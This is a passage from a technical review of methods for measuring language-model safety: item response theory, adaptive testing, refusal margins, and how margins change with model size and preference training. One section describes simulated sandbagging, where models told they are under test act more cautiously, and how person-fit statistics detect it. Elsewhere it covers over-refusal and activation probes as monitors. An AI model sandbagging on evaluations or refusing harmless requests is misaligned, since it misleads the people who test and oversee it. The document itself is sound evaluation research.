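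Some evidence favours a single dimension. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that one dimension may be enough for language models because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text, but it tests this on MMLU, which has no safety content. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) gave each of 172 models a single ability score across 22 datasets, some of which covered safety. These scores predicted held-out results with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.87 when each model had a separate score for each dataset. Much of the accuracy came from differences in how hard the questions were, so the result is weak evidence that the models differ in only one way.

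For early warning, the number of dimensions matters because averaging can hide a change. If a model starts refusing more requests of every kind, its HarmBench score rises and its OR-Bench-Hard score falls, and the average may stay flat. In tests by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, reversing OR-Bench-Hard's sign made the average more consistent, raising the rank correlation between 25 randomly chosen items and the full suite from 0.65 to 0.82. But the reversed average gives models higher scores for refusing harmless requests, so it is a more reliable measure of strictness but no better a measure of safety.

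*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated how well a composite score generalises, using six leading models and four benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. Six models are too few to tell whether the composite is useless or very good. Asking the same items as open questions instead of multiple choice changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, partly because the two formats were scored differently. When Gringras used software that split each task among several model calls, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a sycophancy test, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher on the same items. A trait level estimated in one format may therefore not apply in another.

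### Adaptive tests and altered models

A pass-or-fail result is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing the item. Adaptive testing uses this to shorten a test. It starts from an average θ, picks the item that is most informative at that level, updates θ based on whether the model passes, and repeats. In the table of Fisher information above, a result from an item with a 50% chance of a pass is 25 times as informative as one from an item with a 99% chance. A tester with enough hard items can therefore get much of the benefit of margins without log-probabilities, provided the hard items measure the same trait as the easy ones.

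*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the other models, and compared the ranking from a short test with that from the whole benchmark. The table gives the rank correlation at the test length where the adaptive method first reached 0.90 or, for SafetyBench, where the researchers stopped.

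| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The savings on the first five benchmarks range from 80% to 99.9%, but adaptive selection accounts for only part of them. On AIR-Bench, random selection matched adaptive selection at around 50 items, which is less than 1% of the benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a similar result. With ten items, adaptive selection estimated scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than random selection, but with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

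Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT separates models whose pass rates are close to 100%. On the Anthropic benchmark, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95% of items, and their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Most of this apparent extra resolution, which early warning needs, comes from stretching the scale. Simply taking log-odds turns pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% (43 failures and one failure in 1,000 items) into 3.1 and 6.9. The rankings by θ and by pass rate were nearly identical on every benchmark, with correlations of at least 0.97. A θ based on one failure is also very uncertain, since the same model could easily have had none or four.

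Ranking ten different models is easier than detecting a small change in one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested something closer to the harder task by using system prompts to imitate sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The prompts told the model that it was being evaluated and demanded maximum caution. When the instruction applied to every item, θ on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69, and comparing results from a 40-item test with the model's earlier θ detected 84% of these runs. This is good evidence for comparing θ across versions, but the change was large and towards more refusals, while a developer would be watching for small changes towards fewer refusals.

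When the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, θ rose by just 0.24 to 0.35. A person-fit statistic, which measures how unlikely a set of answers is at the model's estimated θ, did better on these runs because it flags a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones. It flagged 90% of the runs with the category instruction and 97% of those with the trigger phrase. However, the threshold was set to flag 10% of unaltered models too, which is a lot of false alarms for a routine check. A statistic like this could also detect a model whose average stays steady while its results on a few items about one topic get much worse.

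### Fitting probabilities instead of passes

The safety studies by Fonseca Rivera and Spagliardi reduce each reply to pass or fail. So does *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which uses IRT to separate a prompt's difficulty from the effect of its language. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that pass/fail scoring discards information about severity and uncertainty, and recommend extending the method to graded scores. Researchers have done this, but on capability tests.

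Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, introduced Beta-IRT, which fits the probability that a model gives to the correct option. The expected probability is still σ(a(θ − b)). The observed probability varies around it according to a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1, and a precision parameter φ controls the spread. If μ is the expected probability, the variance is

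μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ)

A single pass or fail has a variance of μ(1 − μ), so with φ = 99 a probability is 100 times less variable.

The main experiment used 6,612 checkpoints of small models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. The aim was to predict from smaller models which mixture would work best at 1 billion parameters. The researchers calibrated the items on five mixtures, then estimated θ for the others from only 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks. Beta-IRT matched the best conventional method on three benchmarks and beat the alternatives on four. It found no useful trend on the other three (BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) because their questions all had similar difficulty and discrimination, so no choice of 50 could separate the models well.

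In a simulation, Beta-IRT needed 30 to 60 times fewer models than pass-or-fail IRT to calibrate the items. In the simplest version, where all items had equal discrimination, Beta-IRT needed two models and pass-or-fail IRT needed 64 or more. But the simulated probabilities differed from the true values by a standard deviation of only 0.01. A tester would need 2,500 sampled replies to measure a probability of 50% that precisely. The simulation also had no fixed quirks, so each probability almost determined the values being estimated. When each item had its own discrimination, Beta-IRT's advantage had nearly disappeared at 128 models.

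Errors on the probability scale are also a problem for safety tests. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is a loss of 2.3 nats in log-odds, but the change in probability is only 0.9 percentage points, which is no larger than the noise in the simulation.

In another experiment, closer to early warning, Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half, estimated θ from the easy half alone, and used it to predict how results on the hard half would change with training compute. The predictions were generally close. A safety tester could use the same approach to predict failures on hard items from small changes on items that a model still passes. It would work only for hard items that other models had already answered, because those answers are needed to estimate the items' difficulty.

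With real data, probabilities don't always help. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared the two kinds of score for about 80 models on multiple-choice questions about local culture. IRT based on right or wrong answers predicted held-out responses better than IRT based on option probabilities, which the paper attributes to noisy and poorly calibrated probabilities. The comparison somewhat favoured the binary version, because it was fitted to the same kind of result it had to predict.

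*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) comes closest to joining the two approaches. It fits a single two-parameter model to both probabilities and pass-or-fail results, so that closed models without log-probabilities can share a scale with open ones. In its simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with pass-or-fail results improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 pass-or-fail models. When pass-or-fail models were added to a sample that already had probabilities, the estimates at first got worse, because the method weighted noisy and precise responses equally.

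They then applied the method to MMLU, combining 6,465 models that had only probabilities, 57 that had only right-or-wrong results, and 22 that had both. For those 22, the right-or-wrong results tended to give a higher θ than the probabilities did. Much of the gap probably arises because the two measures score the same answer differently. A model that assigns 60% probability to the correct option on every question has an average probability of 60%, but it gets every question right when the tester takes its top choice. A developer who switched from counting passes to averaging probabilities could mistake this difference for a decline in safety.

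Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, fit log-odds directly, which is closest to modelling a margin. They study panels of language models that judge which of two answers is better. Each judge's log-odds for the first answer are

log-odds = a × q + b + condition effects + noise

Here q is the panel's shared preference on that item, a is how strongly the judge follows it, and b is the judge's general leaning towards the first answer. The noise is normally distributed, as in the margin formula above. The condition effects measure the effect of swapping the answers or changing the instructions, so the model separates a real preference from a response to the format. Safety testers could use the same terms to measure the effect of changing prompt templates.

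Ba and colleagues use the fitted model to compute a risk score for each panel decision. On Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, the panel was wrong 34% of the time overall and 20% of the time on the half of items with the lowest risk scores. The score separated wrong decisions from correct ones better than simpler measures of uncertainty did on all five benchmarks, though sometimes narrowly, with an AUC of 0.794 against 0.787 on MMLU questions.

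Testers without log-probabilities could sort responses into more than two categories. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) fits a separate curve to each option of a multiple-choice question, so that different wrong answers provide different information about ability. A safety test could fit a separate curve to each of refusal, partial help and full help.

### Few models and many items

Exam boards calibrate their questions on thousands of people, but language-model studies have many more items than test-takers, which makes estimates less reliable, especially those of discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each separately. The 25 AdvBench items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that discouraged extreme values raised this to 68%.

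Researchers disagree about whether the data can support a separate discrimination for each item. In the 2025 study of 172 models, Truong and colleagues found that estimating separate discriminations predicted no better than assuming equal ones, probably because they had too few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks with one statistical test, but a stricter measure favoured equal discriminations on seven.

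The number of models also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because many are versions of one another. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose their 114 models so that no two had closely matching patterns of right and wrong answers. Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against average probability and found that models derived from Mistral formed a separate band.

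Item parameters also depend on which models the researchers included. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that they may all change when the test-takers or the items change. A developer comparing versions therefore needs to keep the item parameters fixed, because recalibrating on newer and safer models could lower an old model's θ even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

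Pass-or-fail IRT also can't use an item on which every model gives the same result. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such items, 8% of their total, and a large share of these were safety questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed such items. But margins could still differ between models on these items, so graded IRT could add the most to a safety test here.

### Mistaking response bias for a trait

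Answers can be consistent without reflecting the trait that a test is supposed to measure. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires. About half of the personality items are reversed, so agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates more neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates less.

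A real trait raises the average answer to one kind of item and lowers it for the other, while a habit of choosing high numbers raises both. If trait and habit are independent, the covariance between the two averages is the variance of the habit minus the variance of the trait. For neuroticism, the correlation between the averages was −0.82 among about 21,000 people and +0.68 among the models. Across five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item.

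The same reasoning applies to refusals, with harmless requests as the reversed items. Greater sensitivity raises a model's scores on both kinds of benchmark, while a lower criterion for refusing raises its score on harmful requests and lowers its score on harmless ones. If sensitivity and criterion are independent and the two scores vary equally, the correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 imply that readiness to refuse accounts for roughly 84% to 89% of the variation between models. A trait estimated only from harmful requests would therefore mostly rank models by how readily they refuse any request.

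The standard statistical model makes this worse by assuming that more of a trait is always better, so an AI model that refuses everything gets the highest θ. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) instead gives each item a lower and an upper limit. It multiplies a curve that rises at the lower limit by one that falls at the upper limit, so a model is likely to pass only if its trait level is between the two. For a question about the safe dose of a common painkiller, the upper limit on caution would be low, because a very cautious model would refuse to answer. For a request for help poisoning someone, the upper limit would be so high that no realistic amount of caution would count as a failure. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides sets of items with such limits. A tester locates a model on the scale by using system prompts to push it towards more or less of the trait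 and recording where it starts to fail.

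## Why margins may not grow with model size

Published comparisons give little support for expecting the margins between the same safe and unsafe replies to widen with model size, even though larger language models do better on almost every test of capability. However, most of these comparisons count behaviour instead of reporting margins, and the two can follow different trends.

### Comparisons across sizes

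In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) ran a preregistered pilot on seven Qwen2.5 base models (models with no training beyond pretraining) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each question offered two answers, and Canale compared the log-probabilities the model assigned to the two answer letters. The questions tested whether a model agreed with a view a user had just stated, chose a common falsehood, or expressed a risky disposition such as wanting power.

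In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,044 planning tasks for robots. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. The prompt doesn't say which actions are dangerous. Rule-based software checked whether each plan would work (feasibility) and whether it avoided the danger, regardless of whether it would work (safety intention).

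In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful prompts and compared the results with those from existing, fixed tests. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) is the only one of these four studies that reports average margins by model size. It scored pairs from RewardBench, a collection in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected reply.

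| Study | Models, by billions of parameters | Measure | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canale | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5 and 72 | Agrees with the user's view | 61% | 96% |
| Canale | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5 and 72 | Chooses a false answer | 53% | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama, 3 and 405 | Feasibility | 0.5% | 52.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama, 3 and 405 | Safety intention | 41.4% | 52.0% |
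| Deniz and colleagues | Gemma 3, 1 and 27 | Safe replies, new harmful prompts | 93.8% | 85.5% |
| Deniz and colleagues | Gemma 3, 1 and 27 | Safe replies, fixed tests | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| *Pairwise Reference Alignment* | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.5 and 7 | Preferred reply more probable | 62.5% | 77.1% |

In the last row, the average margin on RewardBench also tended to rise with model size, so margins sometimes grow. But RewardBench covers much more than safety, and according to the paper, strong overall agreement can hide weaker agreement on some subsets.

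Canale's rates came from log-probabilities, but they reflect only which letter scored higher. The rate of risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48% at all seven model sizes. Doubling every margin from one size to the next would not have changed the share of risky answers, so a flat rate like this is compatible with growing, shrinking or constant margins.

In the robot tasks, size improved planning far more than safety. Across 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to feasibility but only 4.5 points to safety intention. The contrast is sharper in log-odds. Between the two Llama models in the table, feasibility rose by 5.4 nats and safety intention by only 0.4. Some models scored much higher on safety intention, including GPT-5 with 81% at its highest reasoning effort and two Gemini models with 72% and 74%. Reasoning alone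 doesn't explain their advantage, because two open reasoning models reached only 56% and 57%.

Despite the decline in Gemma 3, the larger model seems better than the smaller one at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but less inclined to refuse either. The refusal rate on harmless prompts fell with size from 3.7% to 0.3% on the new prompts and from 15.7% to 5.4% on the fixed tests. If every safe reply to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal, sensitivity (d′) rises from 3.3 to 3.8 on the new prompts and from 2.5 to 3.0 on the fixed ones. The criterion (c) also rises, by 0.72 and 0.34, meaning the larger model refuses less readily. These estimates are rough because some safe replies weren't refusals and a refusal rate of 0.3% depends on very few replies.

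Deniz and colleagues also read some of the larger Gemma model's unsafe replies, which often opened with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full. A first-token margin could record such a reply as safe.

The Qwen3.5 models answered between 78% and 84% of harmless prompts. The 27-billion-parameter version gave safe replies to 99.1% of the new harmful prompts, compared with 85.5% for the Gemma model of the same size. That gap is larger than the one between the smallest and largest Gemma models.

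### Base models approach the frequencies in their data

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, whether or not the text is safe. Suppose that after a certain prompt the training text continues safely a share q of the time and unsafely otherwise. If the model gives the safe continuation probability p, its average loss is

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The derivative, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero when p = q. The margin with the lowest loss is therefore

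m = ln(q/(1 − q))

A 90:10 split in probability gives a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, for a model of any size. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, note that the same applies to fine-tuning on example replies. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them.

Model size affects the margin if a small model can't distinguish two contexts. Suppose two kinds of website are equally common in the training text, and 90% of continuations are safe on one and 50% on the other. A small model that can't distinguish them will give safe continuations a 70% probability on both, a margin of 0.85 nats. A larger model that can distinguish them will approach a margin of 2.2 nats on the first and zero on the second. Increasing the model's size therefore raises one margin and lowers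 the other, until the model matches the data and both stop changing.

Canale's larger base models may have agreed with users more because they predict text better. People who have just stated a view usually give answers that fit it, so a better predictor should continue the text in the same way. The pilot did not test this explanation, and its evidence on agreement is narrower than it looks, because its 2,000 test items came from only 55 questions and agreement rose mostly on the political ones.

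The argument applies much less well to the models that companies release. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions and measured the average gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 0.02 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.26 to 0.40 for the post-trained ones. The study measured confidence in factual answers rather than the frequency of safe text, but its results suggest that post-training moves probabilities well away from the frequencies in the pretraining data.

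### Preference training adds a fixed amount

One common form of post-training maximises a reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point, called the reference model:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. Write r(y) for the reward of a reply y, π(y) for its probability under the new model and π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

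r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when a tester divides the safe reply's probability by the unsafe one's. Taking logarithms leaves

m = m_ref + (r_safe − r_unsafe)/β

Suppose the reference margin is 2.2 nats, the safe reply has a reward of 0.8, the unsafe one has 0.3, and β is 0.1. The optimal margin is 2.2 + 0.5/0.1 = 7.2 nats. If these were the only two possible replies, the failure rate would fall from one in ten to about one in 1,300. Halving β would add another 5 nats. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters have the same optimal margin if the other quantities are the same.

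Those quantities may differ. A larger model can start with a different reference margin, and its developer may use a different reward model. Training may also stop closer to the optimum or further from it. The formula covers only the prompts and replies the reward applies to, and a model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts depends on how training generalises.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) illustrates that last limitation. It applied the same training setup to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), larger models gave harmful replies to unfamiliar prompts much more often. With a staged curriculum, which controls the order of the training data, the rate stayed between 2% and 8% at all three sizes. The gap between the two methods was 1.6 percentage points for the smallest model, 13 for the middle one and 29 for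 the largest. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one training run per size, but the 29-point gap shows that the effect of size can depend heavily on the training method.

### Both replies can become more probable

Larger models predict fluent text better, including harmful text. Suppose a refusal and an unsafe reply each have 20 tokens, and a small model gives them average log-probabilities of −2.0 and −2.3 nats per token. The margin between the full replies is 20 × 0.3 = 6 nats. If a larger model raises both averages by 0.5 nats per token, each reply becomes about 22,000 times more probable, but the margin is still 6 nats.

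This fits the multiple-choice results of Schaeffer and colleagues, where changes in the probabilities of the wrong options weakened the relationship between scores and training compute. This happened in at least 82% of their comparisons across twelve benchmarks, none of which tested refusals.

If the replies differ in length, an equal gain in log-probability per token can look like a loss of safety. For example, if the refusal has 10 tokens and the unsafe reply has 40, a gain of 0.5 nats per token adds 5 nats to the refusal and 20 to the unsafe reply, so the margin falls by 15 nats. Using pairs of matched length avoids this problem.

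An average can also stay flat because trends on different items cancel out. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) grouped questions by difficulty and compared the renormalised option probabilities of 56 models. As training compute increased, scores on easy questions rose and then fell, while scores on hard ones fell and then rose. The overall average therefore stayed roughly flat until both groups began to improve.

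One of the hard questions asked where heat "doesn't flow from" under the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.18, compared with 0.29 for an answer that would have been right without the word "doesn't". Safety items could show a similar effect if, for example, a model learns to react to an alarming word before it learns to read the request around it. However, part of Wu and Lo's contrast comes from their method, because they sorted the questions by the same smaller models' scores.

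### More ways to decline

Larger models may also divide the probability of a safe reply among more phrasings, as in this invented example.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the stock refusal | 40% | 4.9% |
| Probability of all refusals | 80% | 98% |
| Probability of the unsafe reply | 2% | 0.5% |
| Margin using the stock refusal | 3.0 nats | 2.3 nats |
| Margin using all refusals | 3.7 nats | 5.3 nats |

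The larger model is safer, but a tester who scores only the stock refusal would see the margin shrink.

Developers also train models away from stock refusals on purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The company's earlier method taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. The new one teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply's reward is

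reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe reply scores 0 however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low because it doesn't help much.

Under the formula for the optimal margin, this could shrink the margin for a bare refusal. If β is 0.1 and the older method gave a reward of 1 for refusing a harmful request and 0 for an unsafe answer, training would add 10 nats to the margin. If the newer method scores a bare refusal 0.2 for helpfulness and a safe completion 0.7, with both fully safe, the bare refusal would gain only 2 nats over the unsafe answer, while the safe completion would gain 7. A tester who kept scoring the bare refusal would record a drop of 8 nats caused by the change of method.

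These rewards are invented, and the effect on margins is inferred from the reward formula. Yuan and colleagues graded written replies for safety and helpfulness. In a controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. A stock-refusal margin could therefore fall sharply without any loss of safety.

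First-token scores might be less affected. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 declines to give instructions for igniting fireworks, then suggests safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. Its reply still starts with "Sorry". A full safe completion might start with general information instead, and a list of refusal words would not include that opening.

### Recipes that change with size

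Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Canale notes that the Qwen2.5 models vary in depth, width and pretraining settings, so differences between them aren't effects of size alone. Developers may also train small models to imitate large ones, or give their largest models more safety training because more people will use them.

Several studies have found that model family matters more than size. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a study of invented answers to factual questions, doubling the number of parameters within the Qwen family moved one measure by about 1.4 percentage points, while switching to a smaller model from another family moved it by about 19. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise found that refusal and compliance varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them. However, that comparison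 used only a few generations of each family, and the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.14).

Training can also greatly change a model's safety without changing its size. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested more than 120 models and found diminishing returns from scale. They also report that one model scored 56.9 out of 100 for robustness to adversarial changes in wording, while another with the same base architecture scored 2.6. They attribute the lower score to distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, without a later stage to correct the model's own outputs.

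The trend with model size can reverse from one generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more of it. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. If size were the main cause, Pro would not have gone from more sycophantic than Flash to slightly less sycophantic in one generation.

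Larger models are safer in some comparisons. *SafeChain* (2025) found that DeepSeek's reasoning models became safer as size increased, from 1.5 billion parameters up to the full R1. But the smaller versions had learned from R1's outputs, whereas R1 had its own reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training method.

### Preference margins without a limit

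The formula for the optimal margin gives a finite answer only if the gap in rewards is finite. DPO has no separate reward model, and it can keep widening a margin for as long as training continues. For a pair with a preferred and a rejected reply, its loss is

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

where Δ is the change in the margin since the start of training. If a share q of raters prefer the safe reply, the average loss is lowest when

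Δ = ln(q/(1 − q))/β

When 90% of raters prefer the safe reply and β is 0.1, the optimal increase in the margin is 22 nats. At 99% agreement, it is 46 nats. If every rater prefers the safe reply, or if the dataset has only one label for each pair, there is no finite optimum. Huang and colleagues show this from the slope of the loss, −βσ(−βΔ), where Δ is the increase in the margin. The slope is never zero, so training can always reduce the loss by widening the margin. But the slope shrinks quickly, and with β at 0.1, it is about 75 times smaller after an increase of 50 nats than at the start.

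Huang and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for ten passes over the same preference data. They measured the gap between the model's two highest logits, which shows how strongly the model favors its top token over the next one but not whether the top token is right.

| Passes over the data | Gap between top two logits | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence | Accuracy |
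|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | 1,630 | 47.6% |
| 5 | 4.12 | 2,045 | 45.8% |
| 8 | 4.38 | 2,409 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 4.51 | 2,137 | 42.9% |

The model's margins grew as its accuracy fell. When Huang and colleagues limited how far the preference margin could grow, the gap after ten passes was 3.77, confident errors fell to 1,480, and accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

In the same kind of training, the gap for Qwen3-8B stayed at about 2.2, so growth like this isn't inevitable. Training for ten passes is also a deliberate stress test, and after one pass the limit made almost no difference. The results mean that a widening margin across model sizes is ambiguous too. If a developer trains larger models for longer on preference data with one label per pair, their margins could grow because of the extra training, without the models getting better at handling requests the data didn't cover.

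### Internal separation improves with size

A model's activations can become more informative even when its output margins stay flat. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) on 20 base models from five families. One task was to tell true statements from false ones, using pairs that differed only in the answer so that a probe couldn't rely on other differences in wording.

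They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUC. On the truth task with a million training labels, the error for Qwen2.5 fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. If N is the number of parameters in billions, the results fit

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Each doubling of size multiplied the error by 0.86. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this fall in error corresponds to d′ rising from about 1.3 to 2.2. The other families also followed power laws, with each doubling multiplying the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5, 0.79 for Gemma 4, 0.89 for OLMo-3 and 0.93 for Ministral-3. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. To get halfway from chance to its best error, a probe needed 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 on the largest.

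Canale tested the same seven Qwen2.5 models. As the truth of a statement became easier to read from their activations, the models chose fewer false answers on one test but agreed with users more on another. The two studies used different questions, and a probe with a million labels can extract information that the model doesn't use when it answers. The comparison is still good evidence that output margins can be a poor guide to what a monitor could detect from the activations.

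Wu and Wei's power laws for probe error are useful to a developer whose margins have stopped growing. When fitted to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the next larger model's probe error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. None of the sources discussed here offers a comparable forecast for output margins. But all 20 models were base models, so the results don't establish that the same power laws hold after safety training.

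### What a flat margin implies

If a margin covers every possible reply and the model samples at temperature 1, a flat margin means a constant failure rate per request. A larger model with ten times as many users would still produce ten times as many failures.

A margin that compares two fixed sentences can stay flat as model size grows, even if the model's behavior changes. A larger model may phrase its safe replies differently, or it may do better on some items and worse on others. Scoring several safe phrasings and reporting each group of items separately, including harmless prompts, would help testers distinguish these cases.

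Two models with the same margin may also respond differently to further training. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on safe replies and then on unsafe ones, and the larger models' safety scores fell faster at first. A developer who releases open weights at several sizes therefore can't assume that equal margins offer equal protection against someone who fine-tunes the model to be harmful.

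Larger models can also be easier to correct. Canale trained the Qwen2.5 models until they chose risky dispositions at most 5% of the time. Each tenfold increase in size cut the number of examples needed by about 70%, although the models started with similar rates. The largest model initially agreed with users 96% of the time, and in two of three runs, training reduced this to the target of 55% after 128 to 256 examples. A repeat of the dispositions experiment on Qwen3 gave a similar result, but it depended on the smallest model. Both studies suggest that larger models can change faster with few examples, in a safe or an unsafe direction.

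Finally, a model that becomes more capable can cause more harm even if its tendency to avoid danger stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of robot plans that were both workable and safe was close to feasibility multiplied by safety intention. By the same reasoning, the share that would work and cause harm is roughly feasibility multiplied by one minus safety intention. This share is 0.3% of tasks for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for the one with 405 billion, although the larger model avoided danger slightly more often.
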